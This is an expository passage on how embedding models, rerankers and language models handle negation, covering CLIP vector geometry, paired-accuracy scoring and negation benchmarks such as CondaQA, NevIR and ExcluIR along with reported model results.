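This result changes the explanation of the failure more than its practical importance. Encoders do respond to a reversal of meaning, but they can respond more strongly to a change of wording. Search queries share more words with some documents than with others, so the wrong passage can still score highest.

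### Missing from the vector, or only small?

If a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.95, the vector may contain almost no information about the negation, or it may contain clear information in a small part of the vector. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, investigated this in the text encoder of CLIP, the model trained on images and captions. For many everyday objects $X$, they subtracted the vector for "$X$" from the vector for "not $X$". All the vectors had length 1, and the difference had a length of 0.31, which corresponds to a cosine of

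$$1-\frac{0.31^2}{2}\approx 0.95$$

"Not" changed the vector in a fairly consistent way from one object to another. The changes for two different objects had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with about 0 for random directions.

To see why this change does so little, write $v$ for the vector of an image, $t$ for the vector of a text and $\Delta_X$ for the difference. The image's score for "not $X$" is then

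$$v\cdot t_{\text{not }X}=v\cdot t_X+v\cdot\Delta_X$$

The first term is the image's score for "$X$", which is usually higher if the image shows $X$. The second term is the effect of "not". It averaged −0.017 for images that showed the object and 0.008 for images that didn't. Both signs are correct. Ranking images by the second term alone put an image without the object above one with it 70% of the time. But the average gap of 0.025 is too small to outweigh the first term. When the query was "no $X$", CLIP ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11% of the time.

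Alshehri and colleagues then isolated the part of the negated caption's vector that was perpendicular to the object's vector and gave it more weight. This raised the share of image pairs in the right order from 12% to about 66%. For these captions, the encoder's output contained usable information about the negation, but ordinary scoring gave it too little weight.

Giving more weight to the corresponding part of the vector didn't help with captions of the form "neither $A$ nor $B$", because that part consistently favoured images that showed the excluded objects. It ranked the correct image first only 17% of the time.

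A consistent direction for "not" would also be of limited use. If "not a dog" and "not a cat" changed the vector identically, the change would mark both captions as negated but not indicate whether dogs or cats should rank lower. Alshehri and colleagues tested this by swapping the perpendicular parts between objects, for example using the one from "not a dog" to rank images for "not a cat". The share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 65% to 51%, about chance, so the useful information was in what differed between objects.

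CLIP is unusual because it learned from image captions, but some evidence suggests that general text encoders also retain information about negation. Zhang and colleagues used their four encoders to compare negated requests with two labels, the name of the request and a negated version of that name. The encoders placed the request closer to the negated label in 78% to 87% of cases, although negation words shared by the request and the label may have helped. Researchers have also improved scores on SemAntoNeg just by giving some of the numbers in existing embeddings more weight, which would be hard to explain if the embeddings held no information about negation.

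### Predicting the vector of a negation

If negation changes embeddings in a regular way, a program might be able to predict the vector of a negated sentence from the original. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, needed such a prediction for a study of Reddit users. They wanted to represent the opinion of someone who disagreed with a headline, but many comments only expressed disagreement without stating the opposing view. They therefore trained a simple map from a headline's embedding $h(P)$ to an estimate of its negation's embedding:

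$$h(\neg P)\approx A\,h(P)+b$$

Here $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed vector, both learned from about 9,000 pairs of contradictory sentences, with each pair used in both directions. On held-out pairs, the predicted and actual embeddings had an average cosine of 0.79. Reversing the sign of every number in the original embedding and using the result as the prediction gave an average of −0.12.

The similarity of the original pairs can be calculated from the second figure. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of its cosine with any other vector, so the two sentences in a pair must have had an average cosine of 0.12. This is far below the 0.95 for "$X$" and "not $X$" in CLIP, partly because these were not minimal pairs. Each pair consisted of one sentence that followed from a description and another that contradicted it. For a description of a man playing a guitar in a park, the two might be "A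 man is making music" and "A man is asleep in bed". The map may therefore have learned what contradictions in this dataset tend to be about, in addition to anything it learned about negation in general.

For minimal pairs, reversing the sign would be an even worse way to predict the negation's vector. If a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.95, the reversed vector has a cosine of −0.95 with the negation's vector. Reusing the original vector would score 0.95, higher than the learned map achieved on its own data. Kang and colleagues placed "not $x$" at $-x$ in their proof, but encoders trained on text do not put negated sentences there.

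### How much a single cosine can reveal

A high cosine similarity between a sentence and its negation is sometimes desirable. Someone collecting everything published on a drug's safety, for example, wants both the articles that call it safe and those that call it unsafe. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what counts as similar depends on the task an encoder was trained for. An encoder trained to match paraphrases may not place a question near its correct answer, because the two are worded so differently.

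Cosines from different encoders are also hard to compare. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that real embeddings are crowded into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a large positive cosine, whose level depends on the encoder. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts would typically be within about 0.03 of 0 for vectors of 1,024 numbers. The highly similar pairs in the biomedical study averaged 0.568 in one model and 0.938 in another. The model with the lower average agreed much better with the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.804 against 0.253 for the other.

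The meaning of a cosine score can change from one task to another, even with the same encoder. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR with a cutoff of 0.80 to detect unsupported answers about federal regulations and a cutoff of 0.58 to detect passages that were new relative to a collection of books.

Converting cosines to a more meaningful scale, for example by fitting them to human similarity ratings, cannot change how texts rank if a higher cosine always becomes a higher score. A negation that scored above a paraphrase before the conversion will still score above it afterwards.

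For a search engine, the order of the cosine scores matters more than their size. If an encoder gives the right passage 0.98 and its negation 0.97, the right passage still comes first. If another encoder gives the right passage 0.70 and the negation 0.75, the wrong passage comes first, even though the negation's score is lower than it was with the first encoder. The size of the cosine matters more when a system accepts every text above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, a system using the first encoder would accept both passages.

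Comparing sentences from only one starting point can still mislead. With the same three sentences, Zhang and colleagues' encoders looked poor when the comparison started from one sentence and good when it started from another. Similarly, a search engine could rank "The drug is safe" first for every query about the drug and be right whenever the user wanted evidence of safety. To detect this error, a tester also needs a query for which "The drug is not safe" should rank first.

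## How a paired negation test is built and scored

In a paired negation test for search, each pair consists of two passages that differ by a negation, along with two queries, one suited to each passage. The system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Tests of language models work the same way, but use a question and its negated version instead of the two queries.

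### Why single items mislead

Each pair in the test produces two rankings, one for each query. A system that ignores negation and always prefers the shorter passage will put the same passage first for both queries, so it gets exactly one ranking right in every pair. Its per-item accuracy, the share of single rankings it gets right, is 50%, but its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets both right, is 0%. A system that guesses at random also averages 50% per item, but its paired accuracy averages 25%, because it has one chance in two of getting each ranking right. A paired score below 25% therefore suggests that a system keeps favouring the same passage whatever the query.

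Suppose a system handles the negation correctly in 40 of 100 pairs and ignores it in the other 60. It gets both rankings right in each of the 40 pairs and one right in each of the other 60, for a total of 140 out of 200. Its per-item accuracy is 70%, even though it handled the negation in only 40% of pairs.

Per-item accuracy sets limits on paired accuracy. With $n$ pairs and per-item accuracy $a$, a system gets $2n(1-a)$ rankings wrong. Each wrong ranking can spoil at most one pair, so at least $n-2n(1-a)$ pairs remain fully right, a share of $2a-1$. Each fully right pair also uses up two of the $2na$ right rankings, so there can be at most $na$ such pairs. Paired accuracy $p$ therefore lies in this range:

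$$\max(0,\,2a-1)\;\le\; p\;\le\; a$$

A system with 70% per-item accuracy can have a paired accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%. The system in the example scores 40%, because every pair it fails still contains one correct ranking. To score 70%, it would have to get both rankings wrong in every pair it failed.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive these limits and ask where in the range a system would land if its right answers fell on items at random. With $r$ right answers, the number of ways to get exactly $c$ pairs fully right is

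$$\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{r-2c}\,2^{\,r-2c}$$

The three factors count the ways to choose the fully right pairs, the pairs with one right answer, and which answer is right in each of those pairs. Dividing by $\binom{2n}{r}$, the number of ways to place $r$ right answers among all $2n$ items, gives a probability. For 140 right answers in 100 pairs, the average is about 49 fully right pairs, and the chance of 40 or fewer is about two in a million. A paired score of 40% at that accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the system's errors follow a pattern.

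The same calculation can separate a system's accuracy from its consistency. In an example from Johnson and Marasović, a system with 130 right answers and 45 fully right pairs matches or beats 93% of random arrangements of its right answers. Another system, with 150 right answers and 55 fully right pairs, matches or beats only 37%. The second system is more useful, but the first is more consistent relative to its accuracy.

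The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true. If a system gets half the pairs right and guesses on the rest, it scores 75% per item and 62.5% paired. If its errors were spread randomly across all items, the paired score would be about 56%, so the system looks unusually consistent even though it is only guessing on the harder half.

The two scores can also put systems in opposite orders. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on passages from NevIR, the search test by Weller and colleagues. BGE, a cross-encoder, ranked the passages correctly for 70.0% of single queries, compared with 64.8% for Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4. But Qwen3-14B had the higher paired accuracy, at 48.2% to BGE's 43.4%.

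The results depend heavily on how the tester treats ties. Qwen gave both passages the same grade for 28% of queries, and Bian and colleagues counted every tie as a failure. If they had broken ties at random, Qwen would have scored about 79% per item and finished ahead on both measures.

Published results are comparable only when they use the same score. Tan and Blanco, for example, turned NevIR into a multiple-choice test and reported per-item accuracy. Guessing gives 50% on that measure but 25% on paired scoring, so their figures cannot be compared directly with paired scores.

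### Writing pairs whose answer changes

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) set out the general method behind many of these tests in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They made small edits to items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the right answer. A contrast set is a group of these near-identical items, and a model passes only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

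Paired tests were designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur when the answer is "yes". A model can score well by learning to answer "no" whenever "cat" appears. A small edit can change the right answer while keeping "cat" in the sentence, so the shortcut fails on one of the two versions.

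Gardner and colleagues recommended that a dataset's own authors write the edits, and do so without consulting a model's answers, because that could tailor the test to one model's particular mistakes. They also pointed out that a low score proves that a model fails on cases close to the original, but a high score doesn't prove that it would succeed on all of them, because nobody can write every possible edit.

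CondaQA, a reading comprehension test, applies the method to negation. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built it by asking crowdworkers to choose Wikipedia passages containing a negation cue and rewrite each one in three ways. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, for example by replacing "not homogeneous" with "heterogeneous". A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, as when a ban on selling and transporting alcohol became a ban on selling it only. An affirmative edit removes the negation, so that in the new passage the event did happen.

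The worker then wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implied and answered each one for all four versions of the passage. According to one passage, unprocessed red palm oil is deep red because it contains so much carotene, and the worker asked whether a shopper who wants carotene should choose oils by colour. Answering this requires working out what "unprocessed" implies, not just finding the word. The dataset has 14,182 question–answer pairs and 219 different negation cues.

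Affirmative edits changed the answer for 77.7% of questions, and scope edits changed it for 70.6%. When the answer stays the same, a model that overlooks the edit still gets credit. The best model that Ravichander and colleagues tested did worse on scope-edited passages when the answer changed. Of the questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it got 91% right when the scope edit left the answer the same, but only 63% when the edit changed it.

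Ravichander and colleagues score a model by group consistency, the share of questions it answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. They also report a paired score for each kind of edit, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both the original and that edited version.

Group consistency is stricter than paired accuracy because it requires four correct answers instead of two. Guessing between "yes" and "no" has a 25% chance of getting a pair right but only a 6.25% chance of getting all four versions right. A model with 75% per-item accuracy could have a group consistency of 0% if it made one mistake in every group. Always answering "no", the most common answer in CondaQA, gives 47.75% accuracy but a group consistency of only 1.35%.

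The paraphrase edits act as a control because they change the wording about as much as a negation edit might but keep the right answer the same. A model that fails on them may have trouble with the passage or the question, or may just be sensitive to rewording. If it succeeds on them but fails on the affirmative edits, negation is the more likely cause. The control is not enough by itself, because a model can pass it by giving the same answer each time. Always answering "no" scores 51.5% on paraphrase pairs and 8.7% on affirmative pairs.

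Editing can introduce new shortcuts, such as clumsy phrasing that reveals which version is the original. Ravichander and colleagues checked for this by training BERT to guess the type of edit from the passage alone. The model was right 34.4% of the time, slightly better than chance.

### NevIR as a worked example

Weller and colleagues built NevIR from CondaQA's passages. They left out the paraphrase edits because a search test needs passages that differ in meaning. They then paid crowdworkers to write a new query for each passage in the remaining pairs. This produced 2,556 pairs, with 948 for training, 225 for development and 1,383 for testing.

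In one pair, both passages describe how some countries once made coins from nickel but replaced it with cheaper steel alloys late in the 20th century. The first passage adds "except in the United States and Canada", while the second adds "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas". The query for the first passage is "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" The query for the second is the same but asks which countries did replace it.

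The workers had to follow four rules:

- Both queries must have the same answer, which in this case is roughly "the United States and Canada". Since both passages contain those names, a system cannot choose between them by looking for the answer.
- The answer must be a phrase from the passage and not "yes" or "no". Both passages are relevant to "Did Canada replace nickel?", because one answers yes and the other no.
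- The query must have enough detail to find the passage in a large collection, which rules out questions like "When was he born?"
- Only one of the two passages may answer the query.

In trial runs, workers tended to copy words that appeared in only one of the passages. A system could have found the right passage by matching those words, without interpreting the negation. Weller and colleagues therefore banned these words from the queries. For the nickel pair, the first query could not contain "except", and the second could not contain "throughout", "elsewhere" or "Americas".

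The ban makes the test almost impossible for systems that match words, because every word in a query occurs in both passages or in neither. The query therefore gives TF-IDF almost no basis for ranking one passage above the other. Other differences, such as length, determine the ranking, and they favour the same passage for both queries. TF-IDF has a paired accuracy of 2% rather than 0% because the ban covered only exact matches, so a worker could still write "versions" when "version" was banned.

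That 2% shows that the ban worked, but it doesn't measure how often word matching fails in everyday searches, where a person looking for exceptions can type "except".

NevIR's pairs are also less minimal than the term "minimal pair" suggests. The passages average about 115 words, and the two in a pair usually differ in five to ten of them. The queries in most pairs differ in two to five words. Some changes go beyond the negation, such as "elsewhere in the Americas" in the nickel pair.

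van den Elsen and colleagues, who repeated the NevIR experiments in 2025, raised two objections to the way the test measures search. One is that paired accuracy is not a standard measure in search and did not appear to correlate with the usual measures of ranking quality. A search engine could place the right passage 100th and the wrong one 101st and still get full credit, although few users would ever reach either.

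They also object that NevIR lacks a baseline for ordinary ranking on the same kind of text. A model might score badly because the passages and queries are unlike its training data, rather than because they contain negation. CondaQA's paraphrase edits provide this kind of control for reading comprehension.

### Inserted cues and the answer change rate

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so some testers insert the negation cue by rule. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing datasets and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each, changing "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

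The rules have to apply the negation cue to the relation that the question asks about. In a question about the father-in-law of someone who won a prize, the "not" must apply to being the father-in-law rather than to winning the prize. Yoon and colleagues used a grammar parser and the structure of the source datasets to find this relation in each question. Some questions also needed rewording first, so that "Who influenced…?" could become "Who did not influence…?"

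Open questions of this kind need a different score, because a negated question can have countless right answers. Paris is not the capital of Spain, and neither is Barcelona. Yoon and colleagues therefore measured the answer change rate. They selected the questions that a model first answered correctly and counted the share for which it gave a different answer once the question was negated:

$$\text{answer change rate}=\frac{\text{originals answered correctly whose answer then changes}}{\text{originals answered correctly}}$$

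Leaving out questions that the model first got wrong helps separate failures with negation from gaps in factual knowledge. A model that can't name a country's capital, for example, may give the same wrong answer to both versions. But this also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. The eight models in the study answered between 32% and 54% of the original questions correctly, so the score of a more accurate model covers more questions, and probably harder ones.

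The difference between the scores is easiest to see with yes/no questions, for which a changed answer is also a right one. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which the original question and its negation have opposite answers:

| System | Per-item accuracy | Paired accuracy | Answer change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the original question's right answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 50% |
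| Handles 40 pairs; gives the original question's right answer to both questions in the other 60 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Handles 40 pairs; gives the negated question's right answer to both questions in the other 60 | 70% | 40% | 100% |

The last two systems are equally good at handling negation, but their answer change rates are 40% and 100%. The last system gets only 40 original questions right and handles the negation in all 40 of those pairs. The calculation leaves out the 60 original questions it gets wrong. An answer change rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on the original questions, which Yoon and colleagues also report.

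With open questions, a changed answer can still be wrong. If a person has two brothers, a model asked to name someone who is not that person's brother could switch from one brother to the other, and the test would count the change as a success. Yoon and colleagues prevented this in one source dataset, about invented families, by keeping only questions with a single right answer. They also checked whether changed answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about capitals, but not whether they were true.

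A model that often changes its answers for no good reason would also score well. A control like CondaQA's paraphrase edits could detect this by measuring how often the answer changes when the question is reworded without a negation.

Deciding whether two answers are the same takes judgement, since "Madrid" and "the city of Madrid" should count as one answer. Yoon and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide. Its judgements matched the majority view of three human annotators in 98% of the 102 cases compared.

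Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so someone who received the question in a message might assume that the "not" was a slip and reply "Madrid". If a model replies "Madrid", the answer alone doesn't show whether it failed to process the negation or registered the word and guessed that the user didn't mean it. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately kept the unusual ones. CondaQA avoids the problem by putting the negation in a passage, where it is normal to state what did not happen.

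### Pairs that are not opposites

Inserting a negation cue does not always produce the opposite of the original question. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna review all 126,756 pairs they had generated, and it rejected 17% of them. The most common reason was that the negation did not apply to the original statement as a whole, and 84% of the pairs with this fault contained "never". For example, "What is never the capital of India?" brings in time, which the original question did not mention.

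People also found these cases difficult. Three of the researchers judged 240 pairs on the same question and were unanimous on 77% of them. Their majority view matched the language model's judgment on 85% of the pairs.

The problem grows when a language model writes the negation freely. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (*Coverage Under Contradiction*, 2026) built CoverageBench-Negate, a search test with about 63,000 pairs of documents, from short factual claims and documents that supported them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote a contradictory version of each claim, then found the supporting sentence in the document and rewrote it to support the new claim. In one document, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became a statement that it "often remains elevated".

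Those two statements are not strict opposites, because a count can stay high for a while and then return to normal. Abrishamchian and colleagues used a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, to judge whether each claim and its supposed contradiction could both be true. Its answers matched Llama's only about 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the judgement was subjective and kept the doubtful pairs, but labelled them so that users could remove them.

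Two human annotators checked 120 pairs and judged the negation a genuine contradiction in 90% and 78% of them. They differed more on whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim, with one accepting 88% of the edits and the other 58%. If an edited document still supports the original claim, a search engine is right to rank it highly for that claim.

### Wrong labels and the human baseline

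A paired score is also more sensitive to errors in the answer key. If 10 of 100 pairs each contain one wrong label, a perfect system would score 95% per item but only 90% paired.

Ravichander and colleagues reduced such errors by having five people answer every question in CondaQA's development and test sets. They kept a question only if at least four people agreed, except for some "don't know" questions that they checked themselves. They discarded 1,160 items from the test set. Even after this filtering, people had an accuracy of 91.9% and a group consistency of 81.6%, so a model with a group consistency of 80% would do about as well as the people who took the test.

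NevIR's human score is 100%, but it is based on much less evidence. Weller and colleagues asked three annotators to rank ten randomly chosen test pairs, and all three ranked every pair correctly. Even if each annotator had ranked a different ten, 30 correct out of 30 would be compatible with a true paired accuracy of about 90%. If they all ranked the same ten, the true accuracy could be as low as 74%.

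Bian and colleagues later reported a human check of 76 queries from NevIR's development set that casts more doubt on the labels. Nineteen queries were ties, in which neither passage was the better answer, and 4 remained unresolved. The other 53 had a clear preference, and 52 of those could be compared with the official label. The human preference matched the label for 47 and contradicted it for 5.

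The nickel pair suggests how ties can arise. The first passage also reports that countries other than the United States and Canada replaced nickel, so it partly answers the query about which countries did. The second passage answers it better because it names some of these countries, but a reader could reasonably find both relevant.

The two human results conflict less than they appear to, because the annotators in the original study had to put one passage first, while the reviewers could declare a tie. Someone forced to choose may pick the official answer on a slight preference. The difference still affects the highest score a system can reasonably achieve. A system that agreed with the reviewers wherever they had a preference, and chose at random for the ties and unresolved cases, would match the official labels for about 78% of queries. Its paired score would also be at most 78%, since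 paired accuracy cannot exceed per-item accuracy.

This estimate comes from only 38 pairs in the development set, and Bian and colleagues present the review as a check on agreement, not as a corrected answer key. They also had one annotator, with help from a model, examine 122 further cases, and the annotator disputed 55 of the labels. These cases were chosen because of ranking errors, so they cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset. Neither review covered the 1,383 test pairs behind NevIR's published scores, so the share of wrong or debatable labels among them is unknown.

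## Paired ranking tests of search systems

Besides holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, the bad advice in the Google result about seizures included giving CPR during the seizure and offering food or water until the person was alert again. Google had found the right page, from the University of Utah, but lost the negation when it extracted the list. Weller and colleagues note that the university later changed the page, which now contains no negation words. A search engine can also fail before extraction, by ranking the wrong text first, and paired ranking tests measure that failure.

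### The first NevIR results

When Weller and colleagues published NevIR in 2023, most search models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The nine bi-encoders they tested ranked both queries correctly in 6.8% to 11.1% of pairs. The late-interaction model ColBERT scored 19.7% in its first version and 13.0% in its second.

Cross-encoders scored highest, from 22.4% to 50.6%. In the MonoT5 family of cross-encoders, scores rose with size, from 27.7% at 61 million parameters to 34.9%, 45.8% and then 50.6% at 2.85 billion. Training data also seemed to matter. Most of the models were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries that contains little negation. A cross-encoder trained instead to judge whether one text follows from another scored 34.1%, almost as high as a MonoT5 model twice its size.

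When cross-encoders trained on such inference tasks made mistakes, they usually ranked the passage with the negation first for both queries. Bi-encoders' mistakes favoured each passage about equally often.

### How a model scores below chance

A little geometry explains why a bi-encoder can score 8% when guessing gives 25%. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the vectors of the two queries, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the vectors of the passages they should find. The model ranks both queries correctly only if

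$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2)<0$$

If the two queries have nearly the same vector, both dot products will usually have the same sign, and the same passage will rank first both times. Suppose the model has learned nothing about negation, so that $d_1-d_2$ points in a random direction relative to the queries. The chance of passing is the angle between the queries divided by 360°. Queries with a cosine of 0.95 are 18° apart, which gives a 5% chance. The chance reaches 25% only if the queries are perpendicular, as if they were unrelated.

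An encoder that gives a question and its negation similar vectors, and cannot match each one to the right passage, should therefore score about 5% to 10%. It would get both rankings wrong as often as it got both right. RocketQA, one of the bi-encoders, did worse. Weller and colleagues report that it got both rankings wrong in about 20% of pairs and both right in fewer than 10%.

ColBERT struggles because its matching step counts a passage word only if it is the best match for some piece of the query. In the nickel example, query pieces such as "nickel" and "century" match the same words in both passages, so they add almost equally to both scores. The word "except" distinguishes the passages, but it is unlikely to be the best match for any query piece because NevIR's ban on copying distinctive words keeps it out of the query. Negation words can still alter the vectors of nearby words, which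 may be why ColBERT scored higher than the bi-encoders.

### Newer models on the same test

van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. They obtained almost the same scores for the original models and added newer ones:

| Type of system | Models from the 2023 study | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word weights (SPLADE) | 8.0–8.7% | 9.9% |
| Bi-encoders | 6.8–11.1% | 6.8–39.0% |
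| Late-interaction models | 13.0–19.7% | none |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4–50.6% | 31.6–65.2% |
| Language models that rank both passages together | none | 11.4–77.3% |

Most of the newer bi-encoders still scored below 25%, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 22.6%. GritLM was the exception, at 39.0%. It is built on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, but another bi-encoder built on a Mistral model of the same size scored only 19.7%, so starting from a large language model does not by itself explain GritLM's higher score. GritLM's developers also trained it to generate text as well as produce embeddings. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may have helped, but did not test it.

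The best cross-encoder, a reranker from the company Jina, scored 65.2% with 278 million parameters. RankLlama, a cross-encoder about 25 times larger, scored 31.6%. The researchers suspect that Jina used more or better examples of negation in training, but its training data is not public.

Language models that were given both passages at once had the highest scores, but also some of the lowest. The smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 11.4%, GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, scored 77.3%. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9% but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 46.3% to 39.0%. Some of GPT-4o's and o3-mini's mistakes involved more than negation. One query was about whether an event was officially organised, and one passage described invitations to formal exhibitions while the other described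 invitations to informal ones.

A model can also do well when judging each passage separately. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write out their reasoning before judging whether a passage was relevant to a query. The training examples came from MS MARCO, with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model, and did not target negation. The resulting rerankers scored 65.1% with 7 billion parameters, 67.5% with 14 billion and 70.1%, the same as GPT-4o, with 32 billion. A 13-billion-parameter version of RankLlama, which was also trained on MS MARCO but does not reason, scored 43.2%. Reasoning probably accounts for part of the gap, but RankLlama also started from a different language model.

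These scores are hard to extrapolate to the models of late 2026. Models may have less room to improve on NevIR than the scores suggest, because human reviewers judged a quarter of the queries in a small sample to be ties. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. In 2026, Bian and colleagues used 24 queries to check whether the language model Qwen3-14B was sensitive to wording. It ranked 23 correctly in the original wording, 20 after they substituted synonyms and 23 after they changed the names. These results suggest that the model does not rely heavily on exact wording, but they cannot rule out that it saw the dataset in training.

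### When the query excludes something

In NevIR, both the passages and the queries contain the negation that separates the right passage from the wrong one. People also use negation to say what they don't want, as in a search for science fiction films of 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests search systems on such queries. It uses pairs of related Wikipedia documents from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require two documents to answer. For each pair, ChatGPT wrote a query relevant to both documents and then revised it to reject information from one of them. Seventeen workers checked and corrected the queries, leaving 3,452 in the test.

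In ExcluIR, a system succeeds if it ranks the wanted document above the excluded one. Each pair of documents has only one query, so guessing gives 50%, and the scores are not comparable with NevIR's. BM25 scored 53.5%. Four neural models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, scored between 58.8% and 68.3%. The same four designs scored between 54.0% and 57.4% when trained on HotpotQA instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of queries in Natural Questions. HotpotQA may also have trained the models to do the wrong thing, because its training examples reward finding both documents of a pair, while ExcluIR requires the model to reject one.

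In a search of the whole collection of about 90,000 documents, BM25 ranked the wanted document first for 49.7% of queries and the excluded document first for 41.9%. For GTR, the best of the neural models, the figures were 59.8% and 24.9%.

ColBERT's matching step is poorly suited to exclusions because it only adds up each query word's best match in a document. Naming something to avoid therefore raises the scores of documents about it. In one query that asked for results excluding a band called the Decemberists, the word "excluding" matched nothing in the unwanted document well, but "decemberists" matched almost perfectly and added a large amount to the document's score.

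*NSFL* (2026) found similar behavior in three bi-encoders. It measured how much each candidate document's score changed when a query for A became "A and B", and when it became "A but not B". The two changes went in the same direction for 69% to 78% of documents and were typically about the same size, so if adding "and B" raised a document's score, adding "but not B" usually raised it about as much.

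*NSFL* proposes encoding the parts of the query separately and reversing the unwanted change:

$$S=S_A-w_B\,(S_{AB}-S_A)$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_{AB}$ are the document's scores for "A" and "A and B", and $w_B$ is its score for B divided by the highest B score among the candidates. With one encoder, the method modestly raised the share of correct documents ranked in the top 20, from 17.2% to 20.0%. It works only if the query has already been split into its parts.

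A good ExcluIR score doesn't prove that a system processed the exclusion. Suppose a user searches for an actor's films other than one title, and the two documents are the actor's page and that film's page. A system could rank the actor's page higher just because most of the query is about the actor. A second query without the exclusion, or with the roles reversed, would expose this, but ExcluIR doesn't include one.

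The same encoder scores very differently on the two benchmarks. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPNet, a general-purpose bi-encoder, scored 8.1% on NevIR but 69.3% on ExcluIR. A version with extra training on negation improved to 18.1% on NevIR but fell to 46.8% on ExcluIR, slightly worse than guessing.

### Which kinds of negation are hardest

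Petcu and colleagues studied whether some kinds of negation cause more trouble than others. Using their taxonomy of negation, they had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of about 1,500 pairs from Wikipedia articles. The pairs covered words such as "not", exclusions such as "besides", affixes such as "un-", verbs such as "refuse", antonyms, and contrasts between "all", "some" and "none".

Of the 20 models tested, most bi-encoders did poorly on every kind of negation. Cross-encoders, ColBERT and all but the smallest language model mostly did well. ColBERT scored low on NevIR but may have done better here because the new passages averaged about 35 words, less than a third of the length of NevIR's, so a negation made up more of the text. For some kinds of negation, the instructions also required the passage to contain the same negation cue as the query, which gave ColBERT a word to match.

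Exclusions were significantly harder than the other kinds, though this may be partly due to the test itself. A page about a Tom Hanks film other than *Forrest Gump* answers both "movies with Tom Hanks besides Forrest Gump" and "movies with Tom Hanks". Both passages are relevant to the second query, so a system that ranks the "wrong" one first has not made a mistake. The two people who checked a sample disagreed most about exclusions, and their paired accuracy across all kinds was only about 66%. The results can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but small differences between strong models mean little.

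Petcu and colleagues also used their taxonomy to check what the established tests leave out. Of NevIR's 225 development pairs, 79 used words such as "not", 54 used affixes and 44 used verbs such as "refuse". Another 31 had no negation under their scheme. Models did better on pairs with words such as "not" than on those with affixes or verbs. In ExcluIR, they classified over 81% of queries as exclusions. Scores there hardly varied by type, because many of the other queries were exclusions worded differently, such as a request to avoid mentioning a person.

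### A correct order can be far down the list

NevIR tests how a system ranks two passages, but a search engine has to rank them among thousands of others. Bian and colleagues tested both abilities together. They put NevIR's test passages into one collection of 2,081 and searched it by three methods. For each query, they combined all the results into a fixed pool of candidates, which every ranker then had to order.

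The starting point was a score that combined an embedding model (70% of the weight), learned word weights (15%) and BM25 (15%). It ranked the right passage above its counterpart for 52.3% of queries, but did so for both queries in only 10.8% of pairs. In about 83% of pairs it got exactly one query right, which is what happens when a system ranks the same passage higher for both queries. It was still good at finding the topic, with the right passage at an average position of 4.0 and its counterpart at 4.2.

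Bian and colleagues also trained a ranker using only the two passages in each pair. It did better than the fused score on the paired test, with 56.6% of queries and 21.2% of pairs correct, but the right passage fell to an average position of 92 and its counterpart to 107. Training did not penalise the ranker for placing unrelated passages above both. Paired accuracy alone would therefore make it look like an improvement, even though few people would scroll far enough to see the right passage.

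Reranking the top 20 results improved both order and position:

| Ranker | Queries correct | Pairs correct | Right passage first in the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused search score | 52.3% | 10.8% | 33.6% |
| Ranker trained on pairs | 56.6% | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

BGE corrected slightly more of the fused score's mistakes than Qwen did, 788 against 753. But it also misranked 310 queries that the fused score had ranked correctly, compared with 65 for Qwen.

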